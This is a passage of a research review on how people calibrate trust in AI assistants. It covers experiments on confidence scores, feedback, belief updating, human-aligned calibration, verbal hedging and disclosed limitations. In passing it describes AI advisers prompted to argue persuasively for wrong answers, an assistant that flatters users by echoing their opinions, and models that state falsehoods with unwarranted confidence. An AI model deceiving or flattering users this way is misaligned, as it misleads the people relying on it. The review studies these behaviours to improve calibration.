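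Like other trust questionnaires, this one measured users' attitudes, not how well their trust matched the systems' success rates. The researchers also ran the two systems on benchmark questions, but these may differ from the tasks users brought. Asking users how often each chatbot succeeds at summaries, translations or references would at least show which uses they tell apart. The logo can't help them do that, because it looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

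## Do users learn a system's success rates from experience?

Users first judge a new system by rules of thumb they formed elsewhere, such as that it will struggle with whatever people find hard. Experience could correct these rules if users saw enough outcomes and drew the right lessons from them. In experiments that show people the outcome of every use, most learn which outputs to trust, though often slowly. They learn much less without that feedback, which ordinary use rarely provides.

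### Learning what a confidence score means

In Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots, the AI's confidence score was the only useful cue. Each participant judged whether the AI was right in 50 verdicts and got immediate feedback. The AI was right 50% of the time in every group, so someone who knew only its overall success rate could do no better than guess.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions, each with a different relationship between confidence and correctness. The table gives the median confidence scores and the share of judgements that participants got right.

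| Group | Typical score when the AI was right | Typical score when it was wrong | Judgements right, trials 1–10 | Judgements right, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

A verdict with a score of 70% was almost certainly right in the standard group, right about a quarter of the time in the overconfident group, and almost certainly wrong in the reversed group. In all four groups, anyone who took the scores at face value would have misjudged how often the verdicts were right.

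In the standard group, the share of right verdicts that participants accepted rose from 72% to 90%, and the share of wrong verdicts they accepted fell from 48% to 18%. If we treat each group's average rates as one person's, $d'$ rose from 0.63 to 2.20 in the standard group and from −0.44 to 1.00 in the reversed group. The negative value means that participants in the reversed group at first accepted wrong verdicts more readily than right ones, because they expected a confident AI to be right.

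In the group that faced the reversal, 44% of participants got no more than 60% of the last 20 trials right, and Li and Steyvers classed them as non-learners. Fewer than 15% of participants in the other groups met the same criterion. The classification is only approximate for individuals, since someone who guessed on every trial would have a 13% chance of being classed as a learner.

### A model of the learning

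Li and Steyvers describe each participant by a rule that turns the AI's confidence $c$ into a perceived chance $v$ that the AI is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The logarithms convert both quantities to log odds, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 2.2 and 10% becomes about −2.2. The baseline $b$ raises or lowers trust at every score. The slope $w$ is the participant's sensitivity to the score. Someone with a baseline of 0 and a slope of 1 has trust equal to the score, someone with a slope of 0 ignores the score, and someone with a negative slope trusts answers less as their scores rise.

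After each trial the participant compares the outcome $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, with what they expected. The difference is the prediction error, $\delta = g - v$, and it changes both parts of the rule:

$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,\delta, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,\delta\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set the size of the changes. The model allows different rates after right and wrong verdicts.

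Suppose a participant in the overconfident group starts with a baseline of 0.6 and a slope of 0.6, close to the group's average. The AI gives a verdict with 90% confidence.

1. The log odds of the participant's trust are $0.6 + 0.6 \times 2.2 = 1.92$, so she gives the verdict an 87% chance of being right.
2. The verdict is wrong, so her prediction error is −0.87.
3. After errors in this group, the fitted learning rates were 0.46 for the baseline and 0.05 for the slope. Her baseline falls to $0.6 - 0.46 \times 0.87 = 0.20$ and her slope to $0.6 - 0.05 \times 0.87 \times 2.2 = 0.50$.
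4. The next time the AI is 90% confident, she gives it a 79% chance of being right.

The mistake also lowers her trust in answers with other scores. Her trust in answers with a score of 50% drops from 65% to 55%, although she has seen no failure at that score.

Over the 50 trials, the overconfident group's average baseline fell from 0.62 to −1.9, and its average slope rose to nearly 3. At these average values, the score at which participants thought the AI was equally likely to be right or wrong rose from about 25% to about 66%. The best cut-off was about 75%, so they had made most of the correction they needed.

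In the reversed group, learners and non-learners both started with positive slopes. The learners ended with an average slope of −2.15 and the non-learners with 0.01. On average, the non-learners had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not started treating it as a bad one. Dropping this misleading cue was some progress, but with a 50% success rate, they could still only guess whether the system would succeed.

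Li and Steyvers also argue that people learn most from the most informative errors. The baseline moved more after wrong verdicts than after right ones in the overconfident group, and more after right verdicts in the underconfident group. But participants couldn't have known at the start which outcomes would be informative, and the model keeps each person's learning rates fixed for the whole session. The fitted rates may therefore reflect something the model leaves out.

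The experiment's conditions favoured learning. It typically took about nine minutes, the relationship between confidence and correctness never changed, and the scores were far more informative than those of most real systems.

### How far trust moves after each outcome

People also learn success rates for whole kinds of task, but more slowly than they could. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used the same simulated assistant for three tasks. It was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, in varying order. After each trial, they saw whether the assistant was right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time.

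The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, which treats a person's starting belief as if it came from some number of earlier outcomes. If the person starts at $p_0$ and gives that belief the weight of $S$ outcomes, then after $c$ successes and $f$ failures the estimate should be

$$p = \frac{S p_0 + c}{S + c + f}.$$

For example, someone who starts at 70% with a weight of 10 should drop to $7/11$, or 64%, after one failure. To find each person's weight, the researchers had asked participants in advance what they would believe after one success or one failure. Participants moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as their own weights implied, so the person in the example would drop to about 67%.

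In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data and found that 67% of the estimates behind this average stayed exactly the same after feedback. People were more likely to change their estimate when the outcome was further from what they expected. The estimates that did change moved by close to the Bayesian step. However, looking only at changed estimates favours large movements, so this isn't evidence that people update almost perfectly whenever they update. Some people may also have changed their minds slightly but left their estimate the same, because moving a slider from 70 to 67 didn't seem worth the trouble.

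Some participants never changed an estimate in all 30 trials. On average, their trust was about 30 percentage points away from the assistant's success rate at the start of a task and just as far away at the end, after ten outcomes. The participants who did change their estimates went from about 31 points away to 21, so they were still badly miscalibrated.

Trust carried over between tasks, which was part of the difficulty. When a person's trust at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their trust at the start of the next was about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict, since the same assistant did all three tasks and a good record in one is some evidence of general ability. But the assistant's success rates differed so much between tasks that its performance on grammar was a poor guide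 to its performance on pictures.

### Confident errors and slow recovery

A run of bad answers can have a lasting effect on how people use a system. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions with an AI's answers and confidence scores. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers. For each question, participants decided whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision and then saw the outcome.

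The AI was normally right 70% of the time, with higher confidence scores on its right answers than on its wrong ones. For one group, it behaved normally for ten questions, gave five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then returned to normal for the last 45. This group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw only normal behaviour. They also judged the AI correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the other group.

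Other groups saw between one and nine confident errors, and the table shows what they did afterwards. The earnings and the middle columns cover the questions after the errors, and the last two columns cover the final 20 questions.

| Confident errors | Later earnings | Average bet, up to question 40 | Judgements right, up to question 40 | Average bet, last 20 | Judgements right, last 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
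| 0 | 207 cents | 6.6 cents | 92% | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 188 cents | 6.2 cents | 87% | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 193 cents | 5.9 cents | 84% | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 158 cents | 5.4 cents | 86% | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 147 cents | 5.5 cents | 80% | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 118 cents | 5.6 cents | 72% | 5.8 cents | 84% |

After five or more errors, people's judgements had partly recovered by the last 20 questions, but their bets had hardly recovered. A single error had no clear effect on betting. Five correct answers given with very low confidence also reduced bets, but less than five confident errors did.

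Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bet as a measure of trust, but because participants could also bet that the AI was wrong, it is closer to a measure of how sure they were that they could tell good answers from bad ones. It also reflects their attitude to risk. Wins and losses were the same size, so anyone who wanted only to maximise average earnings should have bet the full 10 cents whenever they were more than 50% sure. The low bets show lasting caution, which cost people money, but they don't show that people underestimated the AI's success rate.

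Some caution was also reasonable, since a person who has just seen five confident failures in a row can't know that the fault is over. This may be why recovery was slow here while Li and Steyvers's participants learned so fast. Their AI followed one pattern throughout, whereas this one changed its pattern twice without warning.

People also became more cautious about other kinds of question. In a further experiment, the confident errors were in either trivia or mathematics, but not both. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the kind of question with the errors and by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, on the other kind.

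### Advisers with a good or bad record

Chatbot users usually get an argument rather than a confidence score, and often never learn who was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what people learn in this setting. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and stated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. The adviser was a language model told to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true.

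The first four conversations established the adviser's record: a helpful adviser was right in all four, a mixed one in two and an unhelpful one in none. In the fifth and last, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table gives the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in that conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
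|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People who received feedback followed AI advisers with better records more often, but the record made no detectable difference to people who received none. Experiment 3 is the best evidence for this because the researchers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The row for that experiment covers only participants who had conversations. Others saw a one-line hint giving the AI's answer, and feedback mattered for them too. With feedback, 25% followed hints with a helpful record and 6% followed hints with an unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The arguments in the conversations made advice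 more persuasive overall, but people could learn from a record without them.

The percentages in the table show how often participants followed the adviser, not how often they made good decisions. In Experiment 3, the last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so everyone who followed the adviser switched to a wrong answer. Yet the 67% who followed a helpful adviser had some reason to, because a person who starts out thinking every success rate is equally likely should expect a rate of 5 in 6 after four successes, and 1 in 6 after four failures. Participants' own confidence was also a poor guide on these questions, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

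The unhelpful adviser resembles Li and Steyvers's reversed confidence scores. With only two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, and the best response is to choose the other answer. In Experiment 1, 61% of participants still followed the unhelpful adviser on the last question, after feedback on four failures. They were unsure about that question, and a good argument could persuade them even from a source they didn't trust much. Their stated trust had adjusted more clearly than their reliance. In a survey afterwards, they rated this adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 for the helpful one.

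Participants without feedback still noticed some bad advice. In the early conversations of Experiment 2 in which the adviser disagreed with them, 83% accepted the helpful adviser's answer and 53% accepted the unhelpful adviser's. But rejecting individual answers didn't make them more sceptical of the adviser later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

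In Experiment 4, some participants had another person as their adviser. Across all five conversations, participants' final answers matched the AI's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. The human advisers also gained little from a good record. However, they were ordinary participants arguing for assigned answers, and they made false statements in 35% of the conversations where their assigned answer was true, compared with 5% for the AI. Their weak explanations may have cancelled out the benefit of having been right, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a human expert.

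People relied heavily on the AI from the start. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, 83% adopted its answer when it disagreed with theirs. After the AI had built a perfect record, 90% did, but the increase could be due to chance. The main effect of experience was to lower reliance on advisers that had been wrong.

Five short conversations in one session are a small sample of how people use an assistant over months. Four outcomes can distinguish an adviser who is always right from one who is always wrong, but they would barely help distinguish a success rate of 95% from one of 85%. The participants also earned nothing for correct answers, and the adviser was wrong on purpose. An assistant that makes mistakes unintentionally might argue for them less skilfully or express more doubt.

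### Outcomes that users never see

Jones and colleagues give several reasons why feedback outside the laboratory is worse than in their experiments. People mostly ask about things they don't know, so they have trouble noticing errors. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. An employer may reject a job application for reasons unrelated to the cover letter that the assistant wrote. Some questions, such as how to interpret a friend's behaviour, never get a definite answer.

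When users can't see whether an answer is right, they may judge it by whether they agree with it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI recommendations without feedback, concludes that people may change their minds too little and respond differently to advice that confirms their existing views. Agreement is a poor measure of success. Suppose that on two-option questions a user is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They will agree on $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 62\%$ of questions, so a user who counts agreements as successes will undertrust the AI by 18 points. If the AI instead repeats the user's opinion, it will be right 70% of the time but the two will always agree, so the user will overtrust it by 30 points.

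Even when users see an outcome, it can be hard to interpret. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 gig drivers in four American cities a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings by averaging what other drivers had earned at those times. The drivers used it to plan real working days, and 33 completed all seven days of the study. Drivers felt they had earned about what the tool estimated on 49% of days, more on 23% and less on 28%.

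Drivers rated their trust higher on days when they felt that their earnings had at least matched the estimate, and they were about 21 percentage points more likely to keep relying on the tool the next day. But this comparison counts earning far more than the estimate as a success, so a tool whose estimates were always too low would have done very well. The study therefore shows that drivers responded to outcomes, but it doesn't show that their trust came to match the tool's accuracy.

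The drivers also had to compare the tool's estimates with their daily earnings themselves, because the tool had no access to those earnings. Two of the seven drivers the researchers interviewed wrongly thought that the estimates left out tips and bonuses. A driver with this misunderstanding could compare base pay with an estimate of total pay and wrongly conclude that the estimates were too high. Three of the seven said that their first day or two had shaped how willing they were to follow the tool for the rest of the study. The survey data suggested the same effect, but not clearly enough to rule out chance.

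### Rare errors and selective checks

A reliable system gives users few failures to learn from. If an assistant succeeds 95% of the time, a user has a 36% chance of seeing no failure in 20 uses, even if she checks every output. If it succeeds 99% of the time, the chance is 82%. So after 20 uses without a failure, she can't be confident which of the two assistants she has. Learning the success rate for a particular situation is harder still, because she sees fewer outcomes in each one.

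Most users also check only some outputs, and not a random sample. Suppose three of the office assistant's 12 failed citations have obviously broken links and the other nine look fine. If Ana notices only the obvious failures, she will count 17 successes out of 20 and believe that citations succeed 85% of the time instead of 40%. Checking only suspicious outputs can instead lead to undertrust. Suppose she checks the eight oddest-looking summaries out of 80 and finds all four failures among them. If she generalised from those eight, she would believe that summaries succeed 50% of the time instead of 95%.

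Trust also affects what evidence users see. In Biswas and colleagues' three-task experiment, people let the assistant answer more often when they expected it to be right. The researchers showed its answer either way, so even the most sceptical participants could discover that they had underestimated it. Outside the laboratory, someone who does a task alone rarely finds out how the assistant would have done. Ben, who expects most citations to fail, may stop asking for them and never learn that the assistant has improved. A user who overtrusts the assistant keeps asking and has some chance of noticing its failures. In the gig drivers' study, the 18 drivers who dropped out also stopped collecting evidence about the tool.

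### When the system changes

Most AI assistants change while people are using them, so even careful records can become misleading. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes how an update can make users' expectations outdated. Their performance then drops, and returns to its earlier level as they gradually learn what has changed. An update may also improve some outputs and worsen others, so users may have to relearn the success rate in each situation.

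How quickly users should revise their estimate of a system's success rate depends on how often the system changes. Suppose Ben has checked 100 citations from a system and found 40 correct, and then a new version gets 80% right. If he gives every outcome equal weight, then after checking 20 more citations and finding 16 correct, he will estimate the success rate at $56/120$, or 47%, and undertrust the new version by 33 percentage points.

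Ben would adapt faster if he moved his estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, which is a simple version of learning from prediction errors. Starting from 40%, he would on average reach 75% after 20 uses of the new version. But this rule gives old evidence less and less weight even when it is still valid. If the system stayed at 80%, his estimate would keep fluctuating, typically by about 9 points. An average of 120 outcomes from an unchanged system would typically be off by less than 4 points. To choose between the two rules, Ben needs to know whether the system has changed, which he can't determine from a few successes or failures.

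Users don't always notice when an update makes a system worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research in which users often kept trusting a system after its performance had dropped. It also cites a study in which just telling people that a model had changed helped restore their trust after failures. Such a notice could raise trust whether or not the new version succeeds more often, so the restored trust isn't necessarily better calibrated. The notice gives users a reason to stop relying on old outcomes, but they still need to see new ones to learn how often the new version succeeds.

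## How can a system help users trust it the right amount in each situation?

Users who rarely see outcomes need another way to tell which outputs are likely to be right. A system can show a confidence score beside each output, express doubt in words, describe its weak points, or change its behaviour when a user seems too trusting. Any of these may raise or lower users' average trust, but users benefit most if they come to trust the system more where it usually succeeds and less where it usually fails.

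Suppose the office puts a general warning on its assistant, and Ana's trust in every output drops from 84% to 64%. She now overtrusts citations by 24 points instead of 44, but undertrusts summaries by 31 points instead of 11. Her Brier score gets worse, rising from 0.134 to 0.174. If the warning appeared only on citations and lowered her trust only in them, by the same 20 points, her score would improve to 0.107.

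### Confidence scores

A confidence score can differ from one output to the next. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people use these differences. They asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model that was right on about 84% of test records. Half the participants saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, and the other half saw no score. Some also had to decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its prediction, so they couldn't judge the model by whether they agreed with it.

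The scores helped people trust the model more in cases where it was more likely to be right, even when they had to delegate blindly. In a further experiment, explanations of individual predictions had no such noticeable effect.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a problem with earlier research. In Lai and Tan's study of deception detection, the AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%, so anything that made people follow the AI more often would improve their decisions. Information about the AI made participants more willing to accept its predictions, whether right or wrong, but didn't help them tell the two apart.

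The scores in the census experiment closely matched the model's accuracy. But a score, like Ana's trust, can be calibrated overall and still be wrong in each situation. Suppose the office assistant gives 50 summaries and 50 citations a score of 70% each, and 45 of the summaries and 25 of the citations are right. Anyone who goes by the score undertrusts the summaries by 20 points and overtrusts the citations by 20.

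Users could correct for this by learning what the score means in each situation. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to reinterpret misleading scores, but they saw every outcome and had only one relationship to learn. The developer could more easily calibrate the scores separately for summaries and citations, but that isn't enough when the user has noticed a relevant difference that the system hasn't detected.

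### Fitting the score to the user's own confidence

People often have an opinion before they see an AI's score. For example, a doctor may have noticed something about a patient that isn't in the records the AI uses. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) studies how people in this position can combine their own opinion with the AI's score.

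Their theory covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to accept a citation. Let $Y$ be 1 if the citation is correct, and let $H$ be the user's confidence that it is correct before she sees the AI's confidence score, $B$. They assume that if a rational user would accept a citation at some values of $H$ and $B$, she would also accept it if either value were higher and everything else were the same.

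This sensible rule can provably make the best decisions impossible. In infinitely many decision problems, every policy that follows the rule does worse than the best policy, even though the AI's scores are perfectly calibrated and the user is right more often when she is more confident.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Ben looks at 400 citations and feels either doubtful or confident about each one. He then sees the assistant's score for that citation, which is either 40% or 60%. Each combination of feeling and score comes up 100 times.

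| | Score of 40% | Score of 60% | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben is doubtful | 10 of 100 correct | 80 of 100 correct | 45% correct |
| Ben is confident | 70 of 100 correct | 40 of 100 correct | 55% correct |
| All citations | 40% correct | 60% correct | 50% correct |

The assistant's scores are perfectly calibrated, and on average, citations are more likely to be correct when Ben is confident in them. But when Ben is confident and the score is 60%, only 40% of the citations are correct. This could happen if famous case names raise both Ben's confidence and the assistant's score, and many of the wrong citations use a famous case for a point it doesn't support.

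Suppose Ben gets a point for each correct citation he accepts and each wrong one he rejects. He would do best by accepting only the citations with exactly one favourable sign, which earns $90 + 80 + 70 + 60 = 300$ points. But this means accepting a citation he doubts and rejecting one he feels confident about, although both have a score of 60%. He is unlikely to discover such a strange policy. If he treats higher confidence as a good sign, he can earn at most 280 points, by rejecting only the citations with two unfavourable signs.

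A better model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can remain even if the score is the exact probability of success given all the AI's data, because the user's confidence also depends on things not in that data.

They call the condition that prevents the problem human alignment. The success rate must not fall by more than a tolerance $\alpha$ when the user's confidence and the AI's score both rise or stay the same:

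$$P(Y=1 \mid B=b', H=h') - P(Y=1 \mid B=b'', H=h'') \le \alpha \quad \text{whenever } b' \le b'' \text{ and } h' \le h''.$$

The full definition allows exceptions for a small share of cases. Ben's citations violate the condition badly. At a score of 60%, the success rate is 80% when he is doubtful and 40% when he is confident.

When the condition holds, some policy that treats higher confidence as a good sign is close to the best policy. If each right decision earns one point and each wrong one earns none, this policy loses at most $2.5\alpha$ points per decision compared with the best one. With a tolerance $\alpha$ of 2 percentage points, the user therefore makes the right decision at most 5 percentage points less often. This bound is a worst case, and the actual loss can be much smaller. Ben's violation is 40 percentage points, but he makes the right decision only 5 percentage points less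 often, 70% of the time instead of 75%.

One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, or calibration within many groups at once, with a group for each level of the user's own confidence. A given score then means nearly the same thing whether the user is doubtful or confident. The proof is short. If the success rate in every group is within $\alpha/2$ of the score, then for $b' \le b''$

$$P(Y=1 \mid b', h') \le b' + \tfrac{\alpha}{2} \le b'' + \tfrac{\alpha}{2} \le P(Y=1 \mid b'', h'') + \alpha.$$

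In Ben's case, the assistant would replace its two scores with four. It would give 10% or 80% to citations he doubts, and 70% or 40% to citations he feels confident about. He could then earn all 300 points by accepting every citation with a score above 50%.

The drawback is that the assistant must ask Ben how confident he is before it shows him a score. It also needs past outcomes for each level of his confidence. These levels don't overlap, so a developer can calibrate the scores separately at each one. With a fixed number of score bins, halving the tolerance then quadruples the amount of data that guarantees success, a much smaller increase than in Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' general method.

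Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared the theory with 15,063 existing judgements by 471 people on four tasks. As they assumed, people's confidence rose more when the AI's score was higher, whatever they had thought beforehand. The scores were best aligned when people had to recognise American cities in photographs, and this was the only task in which people with AI advice discriminated better than the AI alone. When people predicted incomes from census data, the largest violation of alignment was about 30 points, and people with advice did about as well as the AI. These results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it because there were only four tasks, which also differed in other ways.

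### Testing alignment with a card game

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) varied alignment while keeping the task the same, using an online card game with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, the computer drew one card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The participant saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the drawn card's colour and stated their confidence that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence that it was red and could change their guess. Participants earned 12 pence for a right guess and lost 12 pence for a wrong one.

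The AI used 12 scores. For each score, one pile had more red cards than the score implied and another had fewer by the same amount, so the scores were perfectly calibrated. The researchers varied alignment by changing which cards participants saw. The low-alignment group saw too many black cards when the pile had more red than the score implied, and too many red cards when it had less. At any one score, these participants therefore tended to feel surer of red when red was less likely. A second group saw cards biased in the opposite direction, and a third saw a random sample.

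| Cards shown | AI's scores | Largest violation of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Biased towards the AI's score | original | 20 points |
| Biased away from the AI's score | original | 10 points |
| Random sample | original | 6 points |
| Biased towards the AI's score | recalibrated | 12 points |

The researchers counted how often a participant's final guess was the colour that made up most of the pile, which is the best possible guess. When participants started with the wrong colour, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the low-alignment group.

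Developers shouldn't expect to gain 15 points by improving their scores, because the three groups used the same AI and differed in the quality of the participants' own evidence. In the low-alignment group, the biased cards also tended to push people towards the AI's mistakes, so the AI's answers differed from their wrong guesses less often and gave them fewer chances to correct those guesses.

A developer could recalibrate an AI's scores for different levels of human confidence. The researchers did this for one group, using data from another 302 people, and showed participants the same kind of biased cards as the low-alignment group. With recalibration, final guesses matched the best guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was very strong in rounds where participants had started with the best guess, but weak where they had started with the wrong one. In those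 rounds, the data made an improvement only about 2.6 times as likely as no improvement. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect larger gains from finer bins or more data, but they haven't tested this yet.

### Assistants that answer in words

A chatbot usually expresses its confidence in words, if at all. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's confidence. This helps only if the model is generally more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

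According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a model may know its average error rate but not which answers are wrong. Suppose a model has only vaguely learned the birth years of 100 minor painters. It gives each of its guesses a 60% chance of being right, and 60 of them are. To avoid errors, it would have to refuse all 100 questions and withhold 60 right answers. If it answered every question without expressing doubt, the user would get 40 confident errors.

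The paper argues that models have improved on factual questions mostly by gaining more facts rather than by becoming more aware of what they know. Researchers have trained detectors to recognise true statements from a model's internal activity, but these detectors often fail on new kinds of statement. Models also give some false answers with high internal confidence. Training a model to confess when it has deliberately broken a rule doesn't teach it to confess a factual error, perhaps because it has no internal sign of having made one.

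To solve the problem, a model's confidence would have to separate right answers from wrong ones much better than it usually does. Even with an AUC of 0.85, the top of the usual range, using confidence to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% would discard about 28% of the model's right answers. The loss falls below 5% only when the AUC reaches about 0.95.

The paper therefore proposes that models answer questions they are uncertain about but hedge faithfully, so that the doubt they express matches their own uncertainty. A model counts as uncertain if it would probably give a conflicting answer when asked again. Adding "I might be wrong" to every answer wouldn't be faithful hedging, because users couldn't tell which answers the model was less sure of. Faithful hedging should be easier than perfect accuracy because the model only has to recognize its own uncertainty, not know the truth.

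But a model can be consistent and wrong. If it has learned a common misconception, it may give the same false answer every time and faithfully express no doubt. The paper calls these "honest mistakes" and says that only better knowledge can remove them. They matter for trust because they may be more common in some situations than in others. Suppose the office assistant says "I'm sure" whenever it would give the same answer nine times out of ten. If those answers are right 95% of the time for summaries but 60% for citations, users should trust the phrase much less on citations, even though it is equally faithful in both situations.

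Training models to hedge faithfully is also difficult. Developers might give a model examples in which the right response is "I'm not sure", but the facts it can recall change during training, so it may learn to express doubt about facts it can now recall. It might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure name. Later training to follow instructions often makes models more overconfident, even if their confidence was well calibrated before.

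An assistant that can search the web has access to more facts, but it still has to judge when to search and whether the results are reliable. A low error rate may also come from good search results rather than from an ability to recognize its limits. Users who learn to trust the assistant may then overtrust it when the search fails, unless it tells them that it is answering from memory.

### Telling users about limitations

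Designers could tell users when a system's confidence scores are too high or too low. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI advising them was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

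In one experiment, participants got no feedback, and most failed to notice when the AI's confidence was too high or too low. In the other, the researchers told participants whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during ten practice tasks. The table compares the groups that used the overconfident AI.

| | No support | Statement and feedback |
|---|---|---|
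| Recognised that the AI was overconfident | 26% | 74% |
| Misuse rate (adopting wrong advice) | 41% | 32% |
| Disuse rate (rejecting correct advice) | 73% | 80% |
| Average rating of trust in the AI's predictions | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Improvement in accuracy after advice | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Participants understood the message but responded by relying less on the AI in general. They adopted less of both its wrong and its correct advice, so their accuracy didn't improve detectably. Their trust in its predictions fell even though its accuracy hadn't changed. A better response would have been to subtract about 10 points from each confidence score and still trust the AI's more confident answers more than its less confident ones.

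Even people with the underconfident AI trusted its predictions less when told about the problem, with an average rating of 4.4 instead of 5.0. The message should have reassured them, because it meant the AI was right more often than its scores suggested. Some participants may have taken it to mean that the AI was generally unreliable. The wording may also have exaggerated the problem. For the overconfident AI, the example was a system that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. The cause of the drop is uncertain because Li and colleagues combined the message with feedback and compared two separate experiments.

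When the AI was well calibrated, the same support had no detectable effect on trust or reliance. What people learn about the system therefore matters, not only whether they receive extra information.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested a different kind of disclosure with 418 people in the United Kingdom. Each person judged 15 predictions from an AI that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin lesions. The display showed a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the image areas that influenced the prediction. Before starting, some participants saw no example predictions, while others saw confident ones, unconfident ones or one of each. Another group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot.

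Learning about this weakness made little difference. On a general trust questionnaire, the group didn't differ from people who had seen no examples, once the researchers accounted for characteristics such as people's general tendency to trust AI. When participants rated their trust case by case, the disclosure affected how closely their ratings matched the AI's performance on only three of six performance measures. Whether people saw confident or unconfident examples made no detectable difference.

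The disclosure may have failed partly because people couldn't easily apply it to individual cases. Someone who knows that blurring can affect a prediction still doesn't know which of 15 lesions the AI got wrong. Users could more easily recognise when a statement such as "citations to unpublished decisions are usually wrong" applies, but this experiment didn't test statements of that kind.

Trust also didn't become better calibrated as participants worked through the 15 cases. They never saw the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. The set of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far their trust was from the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for the introductory information. The researchers suggest that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But the set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings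 themselves. If everyone had trusted the AI at 70%, those who saw worse predictions would still have been further from its performance. Much of the 31% could therefore reflect differences in the AI's performance that participants didn't notice.

### Responses that depend on the user's trust

An assistant can adapt the information it gives to how much a user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried this in *Adjust for Trust* with members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Participants solved 30 problems with a simulated AI, saw after each problem whether the AI had been right, and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10.

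Doctors' trust in the AI affected how they treated advice they initially disagreed with. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher. The researchers therefore had the AI add an argument for its answer when a doctor's trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8.

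When participants' trust was low, the supporting arguments reduced their rejection of correct advice by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the AI. When trust was high, the counterarguments reduced their acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23%. The sum of the two error rates also fell, so participants got better at telling good advice from bad rather than simply accepting more or less of it.

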